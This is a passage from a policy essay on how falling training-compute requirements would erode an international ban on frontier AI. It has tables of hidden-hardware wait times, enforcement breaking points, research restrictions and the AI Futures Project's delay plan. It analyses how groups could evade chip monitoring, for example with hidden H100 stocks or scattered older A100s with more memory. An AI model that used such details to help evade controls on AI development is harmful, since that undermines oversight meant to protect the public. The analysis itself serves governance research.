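| Rahman's slowed rates | 1.5× | 1.06× | $48 million | $5 million | 7.4 |
| Research slows more than Rahman assumes | 1.25× | 1.06× | $120 million | $29 million | 12.2 |

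Slowing chip progress alone delays the fall in price by about seven months. Almost all of the total delay comes from slower progress in methods, which is harder to control and measure than chip progress. If methods improved by 2× a year instead of 1.5×, the price would reach $16 million nearly three years sooner.

The fastest rows are not reliable over long periods. A frontier model for $360 is not a serious forecast, and if methods improve 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the price would fall to about $1,000 in five years. The trend presumably has to slow at some point, and the work on scale suggests one reason why.

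The starting price may also be too high. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation, according to Epoch AI. If the starting price is a fifth as high, it falls to $16 million about a year sooner without restrictions, and three and a half years sooner at the slowed rates.

On the other hand, the $490 million figure is a lawful company's training cost. A group operating outside the law that had to buy hardware for a single 100-day run would pay about ten times as much, so a run that costs a lawful company $48 million would cost the group roughly half a billion dollars, before any spending on research.

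Grok 4 is only a stand-in here, since anyone can now download a better model for free. The projection matters for a more dangerous model whose developer kept the weights secret, or for a model slightly better than any that exists when a ban begins.

### When enforcement breaks down

As training takes less computation, more groups can afford a run, and they can do it in a smaller building. The next table shows how long a group would have to wait before it could match Grok 4's training in a two-year run, if better methods kept reducing the computation needed.

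| Hidden hardware | Wait if methods improve 3× a year | Wait if methods improve 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.4 years | 6.5 years |
| 100 H100s | 4.5 years | 12 years |
| 16 H100s | 6.2 years | 17 years |

The bottom row is the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unregistered. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computation, or the size of site, below which the policy no longer works. They look for this point in each of the three things a ban must do: stop the misuse of registered chips, keep new chips from escaping registration, and find the chips that owners have hidden.

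There is no obvious point at which monitoring registered chips would stop working. Inspectors know where every chip is and can cut the power as a last resort. Monitoring becomes more expensive as the limit falls, because more owners could break it. Tracking new chips also works well while so few factories can make them. Secret factories might become practical if much simpler chips were enough, but they would still be easier to find than the small sites using their chips.

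Finding hidden chips fails first, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents with the methods in the open literature. If governments track every new chip, this problem is limited to chips sold before the ban. That hidden stock could only shrink as chips failed, although better methods would let the remaining chips do more. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles and how governments would respond to a violation they found, either of which could make a ban fail sooner.

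*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) looks at the same decline from the point of view of governments that have not yet decided on a ban. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later and rates how reversible each is. Governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring or a rival's refusal to admit inspectors, but widely scattered chips would be difficult to gather up. Barnett rates five of the developments as almost impossible to undo. These include better methods, because people cannot unlearn them, and the release of a dangerous model, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

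In the extreme case, a single gaming graphics card could train a dangerous model, and limits on computation would be pointless. Barnett does not say when this might happen, but argues that governments should act early because nobody can know in advance which step will be irreversible. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify acting immediately in any year, so it cannot help a government decide how much to pay for the option.

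Barnett's first steps would impose fairly small burdens. Governments would locate existing chips, require location checks on new ones, and steer small buyers towards renting from large data centres instead of owning hardware. Universities and small companies would lose some independence, but nobody would have to stop training models yet.

### Restricting research

If better methods would defeat a ban, the obvious response is to restrict research into them. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. By Forethought's argument, though, a cap on training runs might slow research enough by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their work does not establish how much a research ban would slow the fall in requirements.

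Limits on publication may be the most useful restriction against criminals, since an outlaw team would depend on other developers' papers even more than Arcee did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* includes a proposal for governments to review risky papers before publication. American law already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, and lets the government block the publication of sensitive patent applications. Companies and universities with reputations to protect would probably comply with a review requirement.

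Secret research is much harder to stop, because a few chips are enough to develop many new methods, and a valuable method may be small enough for one person to remember.

These powers could seriously harm everyone else. The same paper warns that officials could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could misjudge what to restrict. Scher and colleagues describe restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", though they consider it necessary in this case. Officials could probably restrict what a few dozen known organisations publish, but they probably could not stop a dozen determined people from experimenting.

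### Lowering the limits

Governments could instead tighten the limits as methods improve. If methods improved by 3× a year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years to rule out the same abilities. The MIRI draft now lets anyone train freely with more computation than that. If methods improved by 1.5× a year, the limit would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^23, and the allowance of 16 unregistered chips would have to shrink to two.

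Each cut to the limit affects more people with no interest in frontier AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, about the power that 100 H100s draw. That estimate is many times the number above 10 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a tenth-of-a-megawatt site. One or two cuts seem manageable, particularly if governments announce them in advance, but a limit low enough to cover gaming computers would be nearly unenforceable.

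Rahman proposes first closing a gap in the current limit. Fifty older A100 chips count as slightly less than 16 H100s because they are slower, but together they have three times as much memory as the 16 H100s, which makes them better for training a large model across scattered sites. Capping memory as well as speed would remove that advantage with little burden on anyone except the owners of old chips who would have to register them.

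### What the delay is for

Both responses slow the decline in requirements but don't stop it. Critics such as Belrose consider this a serious weakness, because the ban gets harder to enforce every year and the technology arrives anyway.

Some supporters of restraint accept that superintelligence cannot be prevented but want to delay it. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, believes that people can delay it until about 2040 so that the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". The group's plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles as buying time, publishing what happens in frontier training centres, letting several companies and countries reach similar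 levels, and destroying newly added computing power if the agreement collapses.

Under this plan, published training methods would save a secret project a good deal of research. But lawful developers would keep advancing, so a secret project that reached today's level in 2032 would be years behind them, and they could use their better models to defend against it. The plan also lets training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing progress in methods. Forethought doubts this combination can work, because larger runs make powerful new methods easier to notice.

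Under a ban like MIRI's, defenders would have only the models that exist when it starts, but some defences don't need newer ones. Companies already use AI to find flaws in their software, and they could use the extra years to fix them before a criminal group could afford to train a better model. Laboratories that sell DNA could check their orders more carefully. These defences cost money and need governments to stay attentive while nothing appears to be happening.

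However, no software update would contain superintelligence. Rahman suggests that slower progress would give researchers time to make advanced AI safe before anyone builds it. At the slowed rates, the price under the projection's ban would take about five years longer to reach $16 million, but nobody knows whether that would be enough time.
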